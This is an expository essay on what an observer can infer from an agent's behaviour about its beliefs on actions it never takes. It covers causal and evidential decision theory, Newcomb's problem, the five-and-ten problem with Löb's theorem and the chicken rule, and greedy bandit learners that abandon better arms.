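# What behavior can and cannot reveal about a learner's beliefs regarding actions it never takes

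## What would it take to identify a learner's decision theory from its behavior?

A decision theory is a rule that turns an agent's beliefs and goals into a choice. Any such rule needs a way to produce an action counterfactual for each available action. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took that action, whether or not it does. For example, a driver choosing between two roads home needs a counterfactual for each road, even though they will take only one.

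A learner is an agent that revises its beliefs based on what happens to it. If it always drives the same road, it collects evidence about that road but can be wrong about the other one for years without finding out. Someone watching the car knows even less, because they see only the route and the arrival time, not what the driver expects from the other road. The same problem arises with any untaken action, meaning an available action that the agent never, or almost never, takes. The agent's beliefs about untaken actions help explain everything it does, but it never acts in a way that tests them.

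Economists face this problem when they try to recover people's expectations from their choices, and computer scientists face it when they try to recover an expert's goals from demonstrations. Oesterheld (2019) asks the version of the question most relevant here: which decision theories, if any, describe the behavior of an existing AI design?

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Most decision theorists agree that an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. They disagree about which probability to use. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory rates it by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it. The standard case for telling the two theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

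In the version of Newcomb's problem given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent knows all of this.

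| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent reasons that if it takes one box, the million is probably there, and it can expect $990,000. If it takes both, the opaque box is probably empty, and it can expect only $11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent reasons that the money is either already there or not. Whatever probability it gives to the box being full, taking both adds $1,000, so it takes both. With these amounts, the two agents choose differently whenever the evidential agent thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

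Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reduced the disagreement between the two theories to a single term. Let s be a hidden state of the world, such as the contents of the opaque box, and let a be an action. Both kinds of agent evaluate a in each hidden state and take a weighted average of the results. The evidential agent weights each state by P(s | a), its probability given that the agent does a. The causal agent uses P(s), the state's probability without conditioning on the action. If the action carries no information about anything it does not cause, the two weights are equal and the agents behave identically. An observer who sees only ordinary situations of this kind therefore cannot tell them apart.

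The observer also can't assume that all sensible agents follow the same decision theory. People's intuitions about which choice is sensible tend to change with the example. Everitt and colleagues describe a world where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection but doesn't cause it. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, which strikes many people as silly. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% of the 931 responses favored taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favored taking one.

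### What the observer has to work with

The observer sees situations, actions and outcomes. With enough of this data, the observer can learn the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. If the observer knew the policy perfectly, so that further observation would add nothing, what else could the observer infer about the agent?

A feature of an agent is identified when it is the same in every model of the agent that fits the data. If two models fit equally well but differ on the feature, more data of the same sort will not help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys what economists and computer scientists know about inferring the rewards, beliefs and patience behind a policy. Without further restrictions, the answer is not unique. Part of the reason is that a policy contains fewer numbers than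 there are unknowns to infer. In a world with two situations and two actions, a policy consists of two free numbers, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four probabilities describing where each action leads, and the rate at which the agent discounts the future.

A learner's beliefs can produce behavior that seems to come from a different goal. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows this with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski described six types of proposer by combining two goals (one selfish, one fair) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer half, including two selfish types who do so because they expect smaller offers to be refused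 too often. An observer who sees only even splits never sees whether a smaller offer would be accepted.

### An agent that always takes the 5

In the simplest case, an agent can take one of two actions, A or B. It always takes A, which has a payoff of 5. Payoffs range from 0 to 10, and the observer knows that the agent aims for the highest expected payoff on each occasion. The observer wants to infer what the agent believes about B.

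Suppose an agent maximizes expected payoff and always chooses A, which it expects to pay 5, over B. Its choice shows that it expects at most 5 from B, since it would take B if it expected 6. Any expectation below 5 fits this behavior, and so does exactly 5 if the agent is indifferent and happens to settle on A. Watching it take A another million times doesn't narrow the range. The range also concerns only the average payoff, so the agent's choices can't show whether it is certain that B pays 4 or thinks B pays 0 or 8 with equal probability.

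Economists often get more precise answers than this by making an assumption about noise and using data in which the agent occasionally takes B. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the noise consists of influences on the agent's choices that the observer can't see, which sometimes lead the agent to take the action that looks worse to the observer. Under the usual assumption about these influences, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in value between the actions, measured in units of the noise. An agent that takes A 90% of the time and B 10% would then value B about 2.2 units below A. If one unit of noise is worth one unit of payoff, B's value is 2.8. If it is worth half a unit, B's value is 3.9. For an agent that never takes B, the formula gives no finite number, and the observer can again conclude only that B's value is at most 5.

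Even the conclusion that the agent expects at most 5 from B depends on knowing that it pursues payoff competently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planning procedure produces that policy from that reward function. For example, an agent that always picks the action it expects to be worst, and expects 9 from B, also takes A every time. A preference for simple explanations does not rule this out, because a procedure that maximizes a reward and one that minimizes its negative are about equally simple. Behavior also leaves the agent's goals undetermined. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that any behavior is optimal for an agent with a constant reward. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds an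 agent that values performing the actions it performs, and so needs no beliefs about the world. These agents are contrived, and an observer will usually have grounds for setting them aside, but those grounds have to come from something other than the behavior.

### The worst-outcome argument

More generally, any fixed policy is optimal given the agent's beliefs if the agent believes that every untaken action leads to the worst possible outcome, whatever the hidden state of the world, and expects the actions it does take to turn out better than that.

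This works under either decision theory, with the same beliefs. The causal and evidential agents differ only in how they weight the hidden states, and if B yields 0 in every state, its average is 0 under any weights. An agent nearly certain to take A learns almost nothing from taking it, so P(s | A) and P(s) are almost equal. Both agents therefore expect about 5 from A and 0 from B, and take A. However, the evidential agent must give B a nonzero probability, because it computes the probability of an outcome given B by dividing by the probability of B. If it were certain that it would not take B, it would be dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

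In repeated plays of Newcomb's problem, agents with different decision theories can behave identically if their beliefs also differ. An agent that always takes one box and always finds a million dollars may be an evidential agent with accurate beliefs, or a causal agent that wrongly believes that touching the second box voids the game and leaves it with nothing. An agent that always takes both boxes and always leaves with $1,000 may be a causal agent that fully understands the setup, or an evidential agent convinced that the opaque box is empty no matter what it does, which is consistent with every round it has played.

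Mild pessimism about B may not be enough to keep a far-sighted learner from trying it. An agent that plays many rounds has a reason to try B once, to find out its reward, even if it expects somewhat less than 5. Stronger pessimism will still stop it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this for AIXI, an idealized learner that starts by giving every computable environment some probability, updates by Bayes' rule and plans for all future reward, including any it might gain from experiments.

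Leike and Hutter take any computable policy and build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, then gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. They assign this environment nearly all the agent's initial belief and leave a small share, ε/(1+ε), for the ordinary mixture of environments. They call this the dogmatic prior. While the agent follows the policy, the environment and the mixture make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can shift belief from one to the other. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most ε/(1+ε) from departing, which is just under 0.01 when ε is 0.01. If it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, it keeps following it. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take, and under this prior it never learns the value of departing.

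So almost any fixed behavior can be optimal under some belief, provided two conditions hold. The first is that an outcome worse than the one the agent gets must be possible. If A gives a reward of 0, no belief can make B look worse, so the argument can show at most a tie. Leike and Hutter impose the same condition when they require the policy's expected value to stay above ε.

The other condition is that the observer does not independently know what the agent believes about its untaken actions. In the philosophers' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows the rules. This excludes the causal agent with the imaginary penalty, so taking one box does count against causal decision theory. Economists have studied an intermediate case. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), an analyst knows how much the agent values each action in each state of the world, but not what the agent has learned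 about the state. The analyst can rule out a sequence of choices if and only if a single plan of deviation would have left the agent better off regardless of its information. If B pays 6 in every state the agent could be in, taking A for 5 is a mistake. If B pays 6 in some states and 0 in others, some information would make A the better choice. This restriction is weak. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) reports a result by Shmaya and Yariv for a simpler setting, where an agent receives signals and reports which state it finds most likely. In that setting, Bayesian updating can explain every pattern of choices unless the analyst assumes something about the information.

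### True value, belief and rule

An observer may want to know the true value of an action B that the agent doesn't take, the agent's belief about that value, or the rule by which the agent forms that belief. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. Suppose B would yield a reward of 8, but the agent expects 3. An observer who tries B and gets 8 learns its true value but nothing about the agent. If the observer somehow learns that the agent expects 3, the reason for that belief is still unknown. The agent may have tried B once, long ago, and received an unusually low reward. It may instead assume the worst of anything unfamiliar, or it may have noticed that it never takes B and concluded that B must be bad.

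The last of these is a spurious counterfactual, a wrong estimate of an action's outcome that the agent can hold only because it does not take that action. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can prove facts about its own program and takes a five-dollar bill instead of a ten because of such an estimate.

Causal and evidential agents differ in the rule they use to compute the probability of each outcome under each action. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an older formula by the statistician Leonard Savage, which takes those probabilities as given. The formula describes an evidential agent if the probabilities come from conditioning on the action, and a causal agent if they come from intervening on it. An observer who recovered every number the agent used would therefore still need to find out how the agent arrived at the probabilities. The same problem arises for trained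 systems. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in Newcomb-like problems, a common class of learning algorithms can converge only to policies whose actions are the best ones given that policy. This result describes which policies learning can end in, which does not by itself reveal the reasoning behind the choice.

*Adolescent Econometricians* (Manski, 1993) gives a case where confusing the three badly misleads an observer. Young people decide whether to enroll in school, and the true income from schooling rises with ability. In one version of the model, they look at what earlier students of their own ability earned. In the other, they look only at the average earnings of everyone who enrolled. Under the second rule, expectations are correct on average in every generation but systematically wrong for almost every individual, too high for the less able and too low for the most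 able. If young people follow the second rule and an economist assumes they follow the first, the economist will see that enrollment hardly responds to the returns each person actually faces, and may wrongly conclude that young people do not care about money.

The usual remedy is to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses the term grounding for the corresponding assumption that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. Under grounding, measuring either the belief or the true value gives the observer both. This is reasonable for actions the agent takes often, since experience would have corrected a large error, but much harder to defend for actions it doesn't take. Manski found rational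 expectations often "implausible in the extreme," because people trying to learn the consequences of their options face the same gaps in the data as the economists who study them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also assumes that every action appears in the data with positive probability, and notes that this excludes a fully deterministic agent.

Knowledge of the agent's goals can sometimes substitute for grounding. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues, who recovered professional tennis servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. They could do so because a server's goal is hardly in doubt and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. The recovered beliefs could differ from the true odds, and the work did not establish how the players had formed them.

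## Why would an agent that can prove facts about itself take five dollars instead of ten?

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent takes a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten, even though it knows everything about its situation and makes no logical mistakes. Its wrong belief about the action it didn't take therefore doesn't come from a lack of information, as many such beliefs do.

Demski and Garrabrant set the problem up as two short computer programs, an agent and a universe, each of which can refer to the code of both. The agent cares only about money. The universe pays 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if the agent takes the five. The agent follows three steps:

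1. Spend a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences like this: "If the agent takes the five, the payoff is x, and if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is y." Try 0, 5 and 10 for both x and y.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. If the time runs out first, take the ten.

An agent that searches for long enough always takes the five, even though the five isn't better than the ten, so the search ought to fail and the agent ought to take the ten. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier presentation of the same material, Demski recalled that someone had once seriously proposed a program like this one.

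### Proving that the ten is worth nothing

The agent needs an action counterfactual, but its program uses the much weaker "if" of formal logic. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Suppose the agent takes the five. Then "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0" is true, and so is the same sentence with a payoff of 10 or a billion.

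The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true," then it can prove P. With □X standing for "X is provable," the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could go on to prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising, because "if P is provable, then P is true" looks like something a system should accept for every sentence P, simply as trust in its own proofs.

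The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence C, "If C is provable, then P." Suppose C is provable. Then the system can prove both C and that C is provable, and from these it can prove P. By assumption, the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. The system has now proved that if C is provable, then P. This is C itself, so C is provable, and P follows.

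Most of this also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like C. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of those logics.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the five, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0."

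1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5 for the five, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's proof system contains both programs and can work through lines 1 to 5 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
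7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every line is valid, but P is true only because the agent takes the five, and 0 is the wrong estimate of what taking the ten would pay.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's program to one instruction, which is to take the five if it can prove that it will take the five. Because such a proof would make the agent take the five, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists, and so the agent takes the five. The instruction is flawed because being able to prove that you will do something is no reason to do it.

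Readers of the 2018 version asked why the same argument doesn't prove that the agent takes the ten. Demski answered that the agent's code treats the two bills differently. The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. Even a proof that the ten pays 10 and the five pays 0 would not guarantee that it takes the ten, because its system might also prove P. To rule this out, the system would have to prove that it never contradicts itself, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So line 2 has no counterpart for the ten, and the argument cannot be repeated for it.

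Thinking for longer doesn't help. An agent that gives up early takes the ten by default because it hasn't found the spurious proof, which it could find with more time. Line 2 needs "enough time" to be a definite amount, but Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited resources. The agent's experience doesn't contradict its belief either. It expects 5 from the five and gets 5 every time, so an observer who compares its forecasts with the results will find no errors.

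### The order of the search

A natural repair is to treat the bills equally. The agent could look for any proof about what the two actions lead to, and take the action with the better outcome in the first proof it finds. Its choice then depends on the order in which it searches through proofs.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online post, objects to the whole argument on the grounds that line 2 doesn't follow. Even if a proof of P exists, the agent might find a different proof first and stop there. The objection fails for the program above, where only a proof favoring the five can end the search, but it holds for the evenhanded agent. That agent falls into the trap only if it knows enough about its own search to be sure the spurious proof comes first. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind. Someone else may also control the order in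 which the agent sees proofs, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) works through a case where a malicious program does the searching and gives the agent a proof that is valid but spurious.

Looking at short proofs first works in the simple universe, as Demski and Garrabrant agree, because the honest proof that the ten pays 10 is very short. But if a programmer rewrites the universe to pay the same amounts in a more roundabout way, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does. An observer could then change the agent's choice without changing any payoff.

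*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where the shortest proof about an action's payoff is always the wrong one. A safe action pays 5. A risky action pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent, which it is, and 0 if not. The agent takes the risky action only if it finds a proof, within some length limit, that the risky action pays 10. If it takes the risky action, then its search succeeded, so arithmetic proves that the payoff is 10 and therefore proves its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the payoff is 0. This proof stays short even when the limit is very large, whereas any proof that the risky action pays 10 must be longer than the limit. The short proof reasons from the action to what must have caused it, which is not how people normally work out what an action would lead to.

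*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the search order determines the choice. UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose choices other parts of the world may predict or copy. In the paper's model, the agent can consult an oracle that reports whether any sentence is provable, so time is no constraint. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, asks whether the action provably leads to each one, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If there is a tie, it takes the action that comes later in its numbering, which here will be taking the ten.

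Only two numbers matter for each action: u, its true payoff, and f, the first payoff on its list. The agent always records one or the other. It knows the universe program, so it can prove the true payoff and will stop there at the latest. Suppose it stops earlier, at a wrong payoff. Then two different payoffs provably follow from the action, so the agent provably does not take it. But then every payoff provably follows from the action, including f, so the agent must have stopped at f.

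In Benson-Tilsen's terms, an action *dominates* another if its u and its f are both higher than the other action's f. An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff, and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. The theorem is that exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it.

With two bills, the agent takes the five, even though the ten is worth more, exactly when the ten's f is lower than both the five's u and the five's f. The ten's true payoff matters only in that it must be higher than the five's.

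### A test an observer could run

Suppose an observer watches two agents of this design, Zero and Three. For the five, both agents' lists start at 5. For the ten, Zero's list starts at 0 and Three's starts at 3. In the order (five, ten), this gives f = (5, 0) for Zero and f = (5, 3) for Three. The true payoffs are u = (5, 10), and each list contains every payoff mentioned below.

Both agents take the five. For Zero, the ten's f is 0, which is lower than the five's u and f, both 5. Löb's theorem gives the same result. If it is provable that Zero won't take the ten, then Zero records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and so takes the five. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that Zero won't take the ten. The argument for Three is the same with 3 in place of 0.

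The observer can try to make the ten more attractive by raising its payoff to 1,000 in the universe program, where both agents can read it. Both still take the five, because the argument that led them to it did not depend on the ten's true payoff.

The observer then resets the payoff of the ten to 10 and lowers the payoff of the five to 2. If it is provable that Zero won't take the ten, Zero records 0 for the ten and either 2 or 5 for the five. Either value is more than 0, so the argument still holds, and Zero takes the five and gets 2.

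The argument fails for Three. Three would record 3 for the ten, so if it recorded 2 for the five, it would choose the ten. To show that it does take the ten, suppose it took the five. Its proof system proves only truths, so it can't have proved that it wouldn't take the five, and it must have recorded the five's true payoff, 2. For the ten it must have recorded 3 or 10. Both are greater than 2, so it would have taken the ten, which contradicts the assumption. Three therefore takes the ten and gets 10.

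| True payoffs (five, ten) | Zero, f = (5, 0) | Three, f = (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | Takes the five, gets 5 | Takes the five, gets 5 |
| (5, 1,000) | Takes the five, gets 5 | Takes the five, gets 5 |
| (2, 10) | Takes the five, gets 2 | Takes the ten, gets 10 |

The experiment reveals something about a belief that neither agent had ever acted on. While both were taking the five, Zero had recorded 0 for the ten and Three had recorded 3. The observer could find these numbers exactly by lowering the five's payoff in small steps, because Three switches when the payoff reaches 3 and Zero switches only when it reaches 0. The observer can therefore detect the agents' beliefs about the ten by changing the payoff of the five, which they take, but not by changing the payoff of the ten.

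To read the results this way, however, the observer has to know that the agents search for proofs, that they go through one list per action, that the order of the lists stays the same when the payoffs change, and that the agents can read the new payoffs. An observer who knows all this has probably read the code. Without that knowledge, a more ordinary explanation also fits the table. An agent that thinks the ten is a forgery worth 3, and doesn't believe the announcement that it has gone up to 1,000, makes the same choices as Three in every row. The experiment shows how much the agent expects from the ten, but not whether that expectation comes from Löb's theorem or from a suspicion of forgery.

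The test also removes the belief it measures. By the time Three takes the ten, it has recorded the true payoff of 10. Its estimate of 3 was a spurious counterfactual, which it could hold only while it was taking the five.

Making the right choice doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows they will take the ten and, when asked about taking the five, can only suppose they would have to be blind. This absurd prediction does no harm, because the person takes the ten anyway. Similarly, an agent in Benson-Tilsen's model with f = (0, 10) correctly takes the ten when u = (5, 10), but records 0 for the five. If the observer raises the payoff for the five to 20, the agent still takes the ten. In this case, changing the payoff of the untaken action does expose the error, because the agent passes up a payoff it could easily have proved.

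### The chicken rule

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can still protect the agent by starting every list at infinity. If the agent could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record an infinite payoff for the ten, and would then have to take some action with an infinite recorded payoff. But it records infinity only for actions it has proved it won't take, so one of its proofs would be false. This can't happen in a system that proves only truths, so no such proof exists, and the agent records the true payoff of every action.

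Benson-Tilsen concludes that this is the only search order that guarantees the best payoff when the designer knows just the possible actions and payoffs. Starting every list at the highest possible payoff, if there is one, counts as the same strategy. To see why lower starting points are risky, take the action whose list starts lowest. Some other action might truly pay more than that starting figure, in which case it dominates. The agent will then never take the action with the low starting point, even if it pays far more. (The argument needs there to be a still higher payoff for the agent to miss.)

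The same idea first appeared as an explicit instruction, the chicken rule, which says that an agent that can prove it won't take some action must take that action immediately. Vladimir Nesov came up with the rule in 2011, and Slepnev (2011) used it in a proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Slepnev's agent first checks whether the rule applies. If it doesn't, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

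In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove from the universe program alone that taking the ten leads to 10. Suppose it could also prove that taking the ten leads to 0. The payoff can't be both, so it could prove that it doesn't take the ten. The chicken rule would then make it take the ten, and its proof system would have proved something false. This can't happen if the system is sound, because a sound system proves only truths. The agent can therefore prove only the true payoffs, and it takes the ten. Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, where the same reasoning leads the agent to take one box.

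The chicken rule makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take. As long as the proof system is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so the rule never applies. An observer sees the agent take the ten every time, and would see the same from an agent whose lists start at infinity or a program that consists of the single command "take the ten." Deleting the chicken rule could leave an agent open to spurious proofs, but watching the agent's choices can't show that the rule is there.

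The chicken rule works by keeping the agent from predicting its own action, which Benson-Tilsen describes as crippling the agent's self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also notes that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Garrabrant pointed out in the 2018 discussion that the rule may fail if the prover doesn't draw every conclusion available to it. Such a prover might miss "I take the five" but prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2." The rule checks only for a proof of the first sentence, but a proof of the second is enough to complete the Löbian loop.

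An agent can get the same protection without an explicit chicken rule. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and takes the first action that provably leads to it. If no action does, the agent moves on to the next best outcome. Suppose it could prove that it won't take some action. It could then prove that this action leads to any outcome, including the best one. The agent would have to take either that action, which is impossible, or another one that provably leads to the best outcome, so any spurious proof that survives is harmless.

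This protection disappears when an analyst uses the same method to evaluate another agent. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs Low, in a setting where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. Suppose the analyst looks for the program's best action and checks Med before High. The analyst can prove that the program never outputs Med, and so can also prove "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". The analyst then concludes that Med is best. Having an agent's complete source code therefore doesn't prevent an analyst from making the five-and-ten mistake when evaluating it.

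The chicken rule can also distort the agent's expectations without ever being triggered. In a modified universe, the five still pays 5, but the ten pays 0 if it is provable that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. An agent with the chicken rule takes the five, even though it would get 10 if it took the ten, because there could then be no proof that it wouldn't.

The agent takes the five because, by reasoning about how its own program could come to take the ten, it can prove that taking the ten leads to 0. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the ten only when the chicken rule makes it do so. The rule applies only when there is a proof that the agent won't take the ten, and in that case the ten pays 0. The agent can then prove that taking the ten leads to 0, so an ordinary comparison favors the five, and only the chicken rule could make the agent take the ten. This shows that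 the supposed claim is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it outright.

This universe is unusual because its payoffs depend on what arithmetic can prove about the agent. An observer who can build such a universe has an indirect way to detect the rule, but an agent that takes the five there might simply prefer fives.

Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do is not enough to fix the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. The uncertainty gives it a well-defined estimate of how going right would turn out, but only for a malfunctioning agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an analogue of the chicken rule for agents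 that use probabilities, in which the agent actually takes every action now and then.

### Intervening on the agent's output

Another repair has the agent ask "how much would I get if I replaced my program with one that just outputs the ten?" instead of "what follows if my program outputs the ten?" *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a version in which the agent numbers its decisions. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that behaves normally except at the current decision, where it takes that action without deliberating. The agent then picks the action whose copy gets the most money. Each copy does take its assigned action, so the "if" clause is never false. The agent finds that one copy gets 5 and the other gets 10, so it takes the ten.

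Replacing the agent's output works, but it answers the question by building in a decision theory. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, causal decision theory evaluates an action by finding the point in a world model that represents the agent's action, cutting its links to its normal causes, setting it to the action in question and seeing what follows. Replacing the output is the same operation. In the 2018 discussion, Garrabrant similarly said that giving the agent a private source of randomness, as had been proposed, would amount to implementing causal decision theory. Demski added that the problem was always easy for an agent that can separate itself from its environment. The hard part is making good decisions without being given that separation.

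Whether the repair is causal in practice depends on which runs of its code the agent imagines replacing. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the universe runs the agent's code twice, once to decide what to put in the opaque box and once to see which boxes the agent takes. If the agent imagines replacing only the second run, it reasons like a causal agent and takes both boxes. If it imagines replacing both runs, taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both to $1,000, so it takes one.

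To replace every run, the agent has to find every copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it could recognize a copy that was written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised, and they know of no general method. Benson-Tilsen also considers evaluating replacement programs, but sticks with proofs about the agent's own output because the aim is to understand agents that can find their copies by deduction. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, and the universe contains no separate prediction. Both kinds of replacement therefore give 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, so an observer who sees the agent take the ten can't tell which kind it uses.

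## Does experience, or forced exploration, correct beliefs about untaken actions?

The agents in the five-and-ten problem avoid the ten because of what they can prove about themselves. A simpler learner that only keeps a tally of results can come to avoid a good action through bad luck. Its later experience doesn't correct the error, because it all comes from other actions.

### Giving up after one failure

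Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. The learner knows that arm A pays with probability 0.45. Arm B pays with probability 0.7, but the learner starts with a uniform prior over B's rate, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The learner is greedy, so in each round it pulls the arm it expects to pay more, without considering what it could learn from the other.

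After s successes and f failures with B, Bayes' rule gives this estimate of B's rate:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The estimate starts at 1/2, which is more than 0.45, so the learner pulls B. If that first pull fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the learner switches to A. Pulling A gives no information about B, so the estimate stays at 1/3 and the learner never goes back. This happens to 30% of learners. Another 6.3% leave after one success followed by two failures, which lowers the estimate to 2/5. Over all possible sequences, about 41% of learners abandon the better arm for good. The rest keep pulling B, and their estimates approach 0.7.

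The learners who stop pulling B have updated correctly on what they saw. Their low estimate of B is still a spurious counterfactual, because they could not keep it if they continued pulling B.

Suppose an observer arrives late and sees only a long run of A. If the observer knows how the learner works, they can infer that its estimate for B is at least 1/3 and below 0.45, because the learner leaves B as soon as the estimate falls below 0.45. The observer learns much less about B's true rate. If that rate were below 0.45, every learner would eventually settle on A, but 41% of learners also do so if the rate is 0.7. A learner settled on A is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if B is the worse arm as it is if B's rate is 0.7, and watching it for another million rounds does not change that ratio. A learner that is still pulling B after thousands of rounds is much more informative, since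 it would almost certainly have left if B's true rate were below 0.45.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy learners fail like this. One short proof concerns a Bayesian learner that initially expects arm 1's reward rate to exceed arm 2's by Δ, where the true rates are drawn from the learner's prior. If we track this expected difference until the learner first tries arm 2, if it ever does, its average over all possible histories remains Δ, because a Bayesian can't expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction. A greedy learner tries arm 2 only once the difference has fallen to 0 or less, and in histories where it never tries arm 2, the difference is at most 1. The average can therefore be Δ only if the learner leaves arm 2 untried in at least a fraction Δ of histories. For example, a learner that expects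 0.6 from one arm and 0.5 from the other will never try the second at least 10% of the time. If the density of its prior stays above some positive minimum for every combination of rates, the second arm is actually better in some of those cases.

In Banihashem and colleagues' setting, the learner is a stream of customers who read all the earlier reviews and then buy whatever looks best. The failures remain about as common if customers are pessimistic about little-tried products, but become rarer if even a small share of them are optimistic.

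### When the taken action reveals the untaken one

A greedy learner does not always get stuck. If it knew that the two rates added up to 1.15, it could infer from A's rate of 0.45 that B pays 0.7. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy learner from getting stuck. They define a *decoy* as a function, in the set of payoff functions the learner considers possible, that makes the wrong arm look best and gives that arm's true average payoff. In the example above, if the learner doesn't know the sum, "A pays 0.45 and B pays 1/3" is a decoy. If the set is finite and contains a decoy, a greedy learner has some chance of settling on the decoy's arm forever. If it contains none, the learner eventually finds the best arm.

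The condition is a form of identification in which the learner is the observer. When a decoy exists, two models predict the same results for everything the learner will see but different results for the arm it doesn't pull. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys usually exist in most of the standard problems where the learner repeatedly faces the same choice. When circumstances vary from round to round, the variation can sometimes replace exploration, because different arms look best in different rounds.

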